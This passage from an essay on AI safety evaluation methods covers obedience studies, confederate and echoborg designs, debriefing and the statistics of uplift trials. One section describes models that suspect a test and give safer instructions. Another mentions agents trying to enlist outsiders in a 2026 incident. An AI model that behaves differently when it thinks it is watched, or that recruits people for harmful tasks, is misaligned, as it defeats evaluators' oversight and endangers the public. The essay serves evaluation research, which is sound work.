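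In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson switched the drug to Valium, which nurses knew well, had the caller use the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and left the nurses free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Even with such a small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be above 35%.

Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so their study can't show which one mattered, but the drop from 95% to 11% is still relevant to planning AI-directed tests. A novice alone in a room with unfamiliar materials and no phone resembles Hofling's nurses. Many people who follow an AI at home are more like the nurses in 1977, because they know something about the task or can ask someone who does. Tests that isolate participants in a laboratory will therefore probably overstate compliance.

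Hofling's method would be hard to repeat today. The nurses had not consented, and one of them could have lost her job over a record of breaking the rules. Few ethics boards would conclude that such a study did no harm to the nurses' rights and welfare.

### A hidden person playing the AI

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. Georgia Tech's emergency robot was controlled this way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether an AI could sway moral judgments. Their 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group first heard a supposed AI give its answer in a robotic voice, and another heard it add a short justification. A third group was on a video call with six confederates who all gave the same answer, and a control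 group answered without any influence. On 12 of the dilemmas, the supposed AI and the confederates gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six confederates did. On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.23 for the AI with reasons, 1.12 for the confederates and 1.56 for the AI that gave only answers. Participants were choosing answers to dilemmas, which is very different from carrying out a physical action.

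The "AI" was a set of recordings, which a confederate played in a fixed order. A review board can read the whole script beforehand, which solves the problem of consenting to unknown instructions. Researchers can still study compliance this way, but they learn nothing about how a real model would tend to behave or how competent it would be. If the operator improvises, the fake AI may also give better guidance than a real one. Zhao and colleagues found that human instructors time their guidance far better than current models do, so participants might follow a hidden human more readily than they would follow the product.

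### A confederate who obeys the AI

Researchers can also mislead the model by having a confederate pose as a novice. She points a camera at the lamp and does whatever the assistant tells her, within limits the team has set. The test still measures propensity realistically, because the model is responding to a live scene and a talking person. It measures competence only in part, since the team learns whether the instructions work for someone who follows them exactly. It can't measure compliance, because the team has fixed it at 100%.

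No member of the public is at risk or misled, so ethics review may be light or unnecessary. The confederate can still burn herself, so the test still needs the supervisor and cut-off switch. If she reaches a step that is too dangerous, she can say that she has done it and show the camera a prepared prop. The team can then see how the model would have continued if she had done the step.

A confederate's main weakness is that she knows too much. She may fill gaps in the instructions without noticing, or describe the scene more clearly than a stranger would. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, much of the trouble came from people who left out important details, which a confederate may not do. A team could reduce this problem by having her reproduce mistakes and vague questions from recordings of real novices.

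In an echoborg study, a person speaks words that a computer program chooses, usually repeating what they hear through an earpiece. Milgram had tried having one person speak another's words before Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie introduced the echoborg method in *A Truly Human Interface* (2015). In one of their experiments, which used the chatbots of a decade ago, participants didn't know that a chatbot was choosing the words. Most of those who met the echoborg face to face sensed nothing robotic, unlike people who used a text window.

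An echoborg, a person who speaks words chosen by an AI, could show what happens when an AI hires one person to direct another. The team can still measure what the model says, whether the participant agrees to act, and how the participant does the task. But the participant is complying with a person, so the result is little evidence about obedience to a machine. To separate these effects, a team could vary whether a model or a human writes the words, and independently vary whether the participant believes she is hearing a person or a machine. The echoborg is also a safeguard because she can refuse to repeat a dangerous instruction, although the team must still log that instruction as the model's.

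### Whether participants believe it

If a participant sees through the deception, the test no longer measures what it was designed to measure. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported how 658 participants answered when asked, after learning the truth, whether they had believed the shocks were real. Fifty-six percent said they had fully believed it. Another 24% had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real, 6% were unsure, and 14% thought they were probably or certainly fake.

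*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave lower shocks on average than people who didn't. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter, and that 56% of all participants refused at some point. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a separate analysis of 91 interviews recorded just after the sessions, in which 72% of the 46 obedient participants said that the victim wasn't really coming to harm. Some of the people Milgram counted as obedient may therefore have continued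 because they didn't believe they were hurting anyone.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris dispute the view that Milgram's participants knew the shocks were fake in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They find that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and defiant people reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why anyone would have been so upset by shocks they knew to be fake. They count 20 replications around the world.

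Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the line. In Milgram's table, 62% of defiant people and 48% of obedient people said they had fully believed. Counting those who thought the shocks were probably real, the figures are 85% and 74%, which do look similar. The same table shows that 38% of full believers obeyed to the end, compared with 52% of everyone else. If $b$ is the share who fully believed, the observed rate is

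$$C_{\text{observed}} = b\,C_{\text{believers}} + (1-b)\,C_{\text{others}} = 0.56 \times 0.38 + 0.44 \times 0.52 \approx 0.44$$

On these figures, doubt raised the overall obedience rate by about six percentage points. Even that may be too high, because people who had obeyed had an obvious reason to say later that they had known the shocks were fake. Perry and colleagues seem right that disbelief increased obedience, but more than a third of the people who said they fully believed the shocks were real went to 450 volts.

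Participants in later studies have also doubted the deception. In two experiments in *Aversive Learning and Trait Aggression Influence Retaliatory Behavior*, 78% and 56% of participants believed that another person was receiving their shocks. *What we say and what we do* let participants meet the supposed victim, see the room and feel a sample shock, then excluded anyone who expressed disbelief. Excluding these participants makes the deception look more successful than it was, and may remove the skeptical people who would question an AI. A team should report the results with and without them. It should also ask participants what they believed before revealing the truth, starting with an open question such as "What did you think was going on?", because asking whether they were suspicious suggests that they should have been.

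Participants in an AI-directed test who doubt that the danger is real will usually comply more. But a participant who guesses that the team is measuring obedience may refuse an instruction just to look independent, so the team can't assume that suspicion always biases the result in the same direction.

### When the model suspects a test

AI models can also suspect that they are being tested, and some state this in their output. The suspicion may not change a model's behavior, but if the model gives safer instructions because of it, the test will underestimate the model's propensity to give unsafe ones.

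The problem of a model recognizing that it is being tested is worst in designs where a confederate obeys the AI, because the model is the one being misled. A spotless kitchen and a novice who never argues are both clues. Researchers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is of little use if the model mentions one nearly every time. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Using footage from real homes should help more than asking the confederate to act better. If a team publishes its transcripts, later models may learn from them to recognize such tests.

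### Debriefing

After the dead-wire test, the team would tell the participant that the circuit was off all along, why the team lied, and what it was measuring. Under the APA's standards, the team should explain this preferably at the end of her session, and no later than the end of data collection. It must also let her withdraw her data, correct any misconceptions it knows about, and take reasonable steps to reduce any harm. Because the study uses deception, the team may wait until the debriefing to ask for her consent to use recordings of her.

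The right to withdraw data is fair, but it can bias the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people obey, and 15 of them withdraw their data out of embarrassment. The measured obedience rate falls from 60% to 53%. The team should therefore publish the number of withdrawals.

A false belief that outlasts a physical test can be dangerous. If the assistant told a participant working on a lamp that she didn't need to switch off the circuit, she might go home and repeat the mistake on a live one. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross and colleagues showed that such beliefs can persist after a debriefing. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were fake, students given high scores rated their ability higher than those given low scores. A fuller debriefing, which explained how first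 impressions survive correction, removed most of the effect. In the lamp test, the safest course is to have the participant demonstrate the correct procedure before she leaves.

Distress can outlast a debriefing too. Perry found in Milgram's archives that most of his participants had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. Many found out months later from a report in the mail, a delay meant partly to stop word from spreading around New Haven. In Milgram's follow-up survey, 84% said they were glad to have taken part. But about 200 people took part in an unpublished replication at La Trobe University in Melbourne in 1973 and 1974, and several were still suffering from it decades later. Even after a good debriefing reveals that the victim was an actor, participants still know that they pressed the switch, so part of the harm is what they learned about themselves.

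Milgram's worry about gossip was reasonable, though he handled it badly. Suppose a team recruits 60 students from one dormitory, and each debriefed student has a 2% chance of telling any given later participant about the deception. The thirtieth participant then has a $1 - 0.98^{29} \approx 44\%$ chance of having heard about it, and the last has about a 70% chance. Delaying the debriefing prevents this but leaves people with false beliefs for longer, which is hard to defend when those beliefs are about electricity. Recruiting people who don't know one another is better. John Edlund and colleagues found in *Whatever Happens in the Laboratory Stays in the Laboratory* (2009) that asking students both in class and in the laboratory to keep quiet also reduced leaks.

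Debriefing can't remove a skill that participants have learned. In Bellos and colleagues' study, participants did much better unaided after doing a task with the AI. That is a benefit if the task is applying a tourniquet, but if it is a proxy for making a weapon, some participants leave more capable of causing harm. Telling them which dangerous activity the harmless task stood in for could make this worse, because they would also learn how their new skill could be used. Standard 8.08 lets psychologists withhold information for "scientific or humane" reasons if they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm, and the Common Rule requires disclosure only where appropriate. A team could use these exceptions to describe the purpose in general terms. It is better to reduce the risk before the test starts by choosing skills that ordinary courses already teach and dividing a hazardous sequence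 among different people, although the team then can't observe whether one person could complete it all.

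## What the results can show about dangerous capability

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely an attempt is to end in harm. For a task that an AI directs, that chance is the product of propensity, compliance and competence, provided all three refer to the same circumstances:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid c) = P(\text{instruction} \mid c) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{instruction}, c) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{followed}, c)$$

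Here $c$ stands for the model, the person, the task and the setting. Every compromise that keeps participants safe changes $c$. Researchers estimate the first factor with a confederate in a tidy kitchen, the second with a student in a headset, and the third with a novice at a workbench. Each estimate may be accurate for its own $c$, but their product doesn't describe any real situation.

### Why separate results don't multiply

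Multiplying the compliance rate from one study by the success rate from another can give the wrong estimate of how many people would carry out a harmful task, because those who obey may not be those who can do it. In an invented population, half the people are trusting and clumsy, following 90% of harmful instructions and succeeding at 5% of tasks. The other half are wary and skilled, following 10% and succeeding at 50%. A compliance study would find that 50% of people follow the instruction, and a competence study in which everyone has to attempt the task would find a success rate of 27.5%. Multiplying the two gives about 14%, but the share of people who both obey and succeed is under 5%, because most of those who obey are clumsy. If the trusting people were the skilled ones, that share would be about 23%.

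Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the chance of finishing all three core tasks in its trial is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the overall success rates for the three tasks gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the other group, but 5.2% and 6.6% actually finished. The calculated rates are too low and put the wrong group ahead. One reason is that participants had to pass the first task before attempting the third, as Hong and colleagues explain, so the overall rate for the third already includes success at the first. Another is that people who are good at one laboratory task are probably good at others.

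Changed conditions can also make a model look safer than it is. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, separates safe choices from failures to do anything useful. When the researchers removed the agents' screenshots on 200 test cases, the average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the remaining cases, about 20% were unsafe with screenshots and 18% without, so the study gives little reason to think the agents became more careful. A kitchen assistant with a badly placed camera could similarly give few dangerous instructions because it gives few instructions at all.

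### How wide the bound becomes

In this hypothetical example, an AI agent hires strangers to carry out a harmful physical task, and researchers have studied each factor separately. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | Source of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the instruction | Confederates and recorded footage | 2% | 40% |
| Person follows it | Virtual reality and staged danger | 10% | 60% |
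| Action succeeds | Harmless proxy task | 1% | 20% |
| Harm per attempt | Product of the three | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 4.8% (about 1 in 21) |

Multiplying the high ends of the three ranges gives a probability 2,400 times the one from multiplying the low ends, even though none of the ranges is absurdly wide. If the agent made a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% at the low end and practically 100% at the high end, so a regulator could use the estimates to justify either doing nothing or banning the AI product.

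The three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the combined interval shrinks to between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which is still a hundredfold range. The errors may not be independent, for example if the figures for compliance and success both come from students on one campus.

The chain is more useful for ruling out harm, because one small factor limits the whole product. If a developer could show that its model gives the instruction in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts, the other two factors would hardly matter. But by the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 independent runs with no dangerous instruction, under conditions as demanding as those a determined user would create.

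### Which way each substitute errs

To correct an estimate, a team needs to know at least whether it is too high or too low. The table gives the likely direction of the error for each substitute. For accidents, "success" means that the harm happens.

| Substitute | Factor measured | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | Success | Unknown | Leaving out hard steps raises the rate. Short deadlines and participants new to AI lower it. |
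| Simulated danger | Compliance | Unknown | Following is easier when nobody can be burned, but real fear might make people cling to a guide or run from it. |
| Robot in place of a person | Instruction | Unknown | A model may do something itself that it would not tell a person to do, or the reverse. |
| Robot in place of a person | Success | Usually too low | People handle most objects better than robots do. |
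| Confederate posing as a victim | Compliance | Usually too high | Participants who doubt that the victim is suffering tend to obey more. |
| Confederate who obeys the AI | Instruction | Probably too low | The model may suspect a test and behave more carefully. |
| Confederate who obeys the AI | Success | Usually too high | She knows too much and fills gaps in the instructions. |
| Supervised stop | Compliance | Unknown | A supervisor makes some participants bolder and others more careful. |
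| Supervised stop | Success | Depends on the counting | Counting stopped sessions as harmless gives too low a rate. Counting them all as accidents gives too high a one. |

In four of the nine rows, including the 59% who followed the robot in virtual reality, it is unknown whether the result overstates or understates the real danger. Researchers sometimes call a result conservative, meaning that the real danger is probably smaller than the estimate. They can defend that description for a study in which a confederate poses as a victim, but not for one in virtual reality.

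### Why a success usually counts for more than a failure

Suppose a trial tests whether AI helps novices with a hazardous skill. The result matters to the extent that it is more likely if the AI helps than if it doesn't. With power $w$ to detect an effect of a given size and a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by

$$\frac{w}{\alpha} \ \text{ if significant,} \qquad \frac{1-w}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ if not.}$$

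Hong and colleagues calculated their trial's power for two sizes of effect. The table adds a trial with 95% power and assumes a 5% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Effect | Power | Significant result multiplies the odds by | Null result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds of finishing | 36% | 7.2 | 0.67 |
| AI triples the odds of finishing | 73% | 14.6 | 0.28 |
| Any effect the trial can detect with 95% power | 95% | 19 | 0.05 |

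Someone who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to have doubled the odds of finishing or made no difference should still put the chance of doubling at about 40% after the null result. A significant result would have raised it to 88%. With 95% power, the two results would be equally informative, each shifting the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of 19.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Active Site's trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise in completion, from about 7% to 33%, so its null result is strong evidence against an effect that large in mid-2025. But a doubling could also matter if many people were trying.

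They also want researchers to use an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". This test checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance. The confidence interval for Active Site's main result reached 2.62, so the trial could have supported the claim that AI multiplied completion by less than three, but not by less than two.

### What researchers who run these studies report

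More participants would fix low statistical power, but there are other reasons to distrust a null result. Paskov and colleagues collected several such reasons from people who run human uplift studies. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 researchers, found through published studies and personal referrals, and held 30- to 70-minute interviews with the 16 who agreed. Two people independently coded every transcript for recurring themes.

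Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own tests. Two members of the team had also worked on the Active Site trial. The findings are best read as a list of problems that experienced people have met, not as a measure of how common each one is.

A cybersecurity researcher worried that the practice networks did not resemble real ones, and asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" This is a fair objection to using the size of the benefit as a forecast, but it is a little too harsh, since an unrealistic task can still show that a skill exists.

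Untested routes are a more serious problem. Another interviewee said that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to one route to study anything at all, and that finding no benefit from AI on that route doesn't rule out a benefit on others. If there are ten ways to do some harm and AI helps with only one, a study of one route picked at random has a 90% chance of missing it, however many participants the study has.

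Suitable participants are also hard to find. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so studies use students or professionals with different motives. Even law-abiding participants can be too expensive to recruit, and one interviewee who wanted to study practicing lawyers settled for law students. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers who don't explain such limits invite overconfident conclusions about the people the study is meant to represent.

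Participants may also be unskilled at using AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used AI to benefit little from it at first, and perhaps much more six months later. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, so lack of skill with AI may hold people back less now.

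### What a success proves, and when failure proves more

Success on a proxy task is strong evidence only of the skills that the proxy shares with the dangerous task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems in biology to solve at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and their odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.16. These results leave little doubt that AI helps beginners find and interpret information. They don't show that it helps with handling cells, where Active Site measured a much smaller benefit.

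The asymmetry reverses when the proxy is much easier than the real task. Suppose 40% of people who could do the dangerous task would pass a demanding proxy, compared with 2% of those who couldn't. Passing multiplies the odds that someone has the skill by 20, while failing multiplies them by about 0.6. If instead the proxy is so easy that 99% of capable people and 80% of the rest would pass, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.24, while failing divides them by 20. For example, if novices with AI can't wire a lamp to a battery, they almost certainly can't rewire a house. The Los Alamos task was closer to the easy kind.

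The same reversal occurs when a team repeats a test many times and counts the harmful outcomes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation compares a risky model, which does harm at rate $p$, with one that does so half as often. After $n$ independent trials, a clean record and a single failure carry equal weight at roughly

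$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n} \approx \frac{0.69}{n}$$

A clean record is stronger evidence above a certain rate of harm, because harm would then be common enough for its absence to be surprising. That rate is about 1 in 750 for a benchmark of 520 prompts and about 3.5% for twenty supervised kitchen sessions.

Kaur's comparison needs some care when rates of harm are high. If the risky model does harm once in 100 trials, it should produce about five failures in 520 trials, and the safer one between two and three. A single failure would then also be evidence for the safer model, though, as Kaur says, a clean record is stronger evidence.

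How often a test produces harm is a poor guide to its value, as Kaur also shows. If a test produces harm with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one run without harm is as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses on a benchmark where dangerous models cause harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe ones on 1 in 2,000. A test that produces harm with 90% of both kinds can't distinguish them. Similarly, an obedience study provides no evidence about a particular AI if people would follow any confident voice.

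### How much weight a physical trial should carry

Hong and colleagues argue that AI safety assessments need validation in the physical world, because benchmark scores had suggested a larger benefit than novices got in the laboratory. The best support for this is that the trial surprised informed people and changed some minds. After the results came out, Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of their forecasters again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. But the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, which could have narrowed the range even without the trial.

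People may anchor on a trial for too long. The same forecasters' cautious predictions for 2026 models may already be out of date, given Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis.

Other critics think the trials study the wrong people. People with training know which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a more capable model will probably help them before it helps a beginner. By the time a trial shows that a model helps novices, models may have been helping experts for years. Past attacks give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US government biodefense researcher.

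The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 with relevant training, and that one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That makes 100 novices and an average of 0.1 experts. Experts as a group are the greater danger only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could be true of a very difficult task, where one novice in 5,000 and half the experts might succeed, but not of an easier one.

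The two sides also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that in biology, skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, call inexperience a weak defense because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Their combined 60 or so years of laboratory experience deserve respect, but the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey were experienced too, and they overestimated the novices most. Both views could be right over different periods, since someone who practices for two years may master a skill that most beginners fail to learn in eight weeks.

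Trials with experts would be harder to run. METR's commentary calls for pilots now, but notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ so much that a team might have each one do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but what someone learns from the AI can carry over to the second task, as it did in Bellos and colleagues' study. Researchers can start with a trial that falls between novice and expert trials. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by AISI, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI, so that the team could compare the AI's effect across skill tiers.

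METR's commentary takes a third position, that physical trials may be "first among equals" but are only one source of evidence. Its author says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Paskov and colleagues likewise want policy to rest on several studies with complementary designs. If methods with different weaknesses agree, a shared error is less likely to explain the result.

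That position can become an excuse, since a company with five kinds of evidence can emphasize the most reassuring one. Several studies can also share a flaw, such as using students or the same outdated models. The third position is still the best of the three, provided that each study's weight depends on the factor it measures. A physical trial such as Active Site's should count for more than any questionnaire in judging whether guided novices can do the work. It should count for almost nothing in judging whether a model with its safety filters on would give the instructions, or whether a stranger would obey them, because Active Site switched off the filters and recruited people willing to do the tasks.

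### Narrowing the gap without adding risk

Researchers could learn more from harmless tasks if they checked how well one predicts another. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are on several dimensions, then testing whether performance on a proxy task predicts performance on similar harmless ones. Before applying the proxy to something dangerous, a team might require it to explain more than 25% of the variation in held-out results. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which indicates some predictive value but is low for a decision about mass harm.

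Registering predictions in advance takes little effort and exposes nobody to danger. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said beforehand how different results would change their estimates of outbreak risk, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. A company could similarly commit in advance to specific safeguards if completion passed a stated level. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes review sensitive study plans and store them securely before data collection begins.

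Studying real deployment can provide evidence that laboratory studies can't. Companies often release products in stages, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed comparing people who get access early with those who wait. If the order depends on something like server capacity, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The study adds no risk because the release would happen anyway.

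Such a comparison needs a very large number of users. Suppose two regions each have a million users, and about 1,000 in each normally burn themselves while cooking in a year. If an assistant caused 100 extra burns in one region, the difference would be only about twice what chance alone typically produces. Deliberate misuse is far rarer than cooking burns, so a staged release would almost never reveal it.

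For rare harms, incident records are more useful because each incident brings together a real model, person and setting. The AISI incident in July 2026 showed that agents might try to enlist outsiders, which the test had not been designed to measure. But records seldom show how many attempts ended without harm, so they can prove that something is possible without showing how often it happens. Marketplaces such as RentAHuman could help by recording how many workers saw a suspicious request, how many refused and how many carried it out.

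Shared task libraries would make separate studies easier to compare. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that groups of organizations develop tasks together, consult specialists on how well each task represents the real activity, and measure progress on parts of each task. Laboratories could then test different people and models on the same task and pool the results, which would give them more statistical power than most could achieve alone.

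A flaw in a shared task library affects every study that uses it. If the tasks leave out buying materials, for example, those studies will miss any help AI gives with that step. Developers might also train models on published tasks, deliberately or not, which would raise scores without an equal gain in general skill. The groups running a library could keep some tasks private, replace them regularly, and include harmless versions of the buying and setup steps that most trials have left out.
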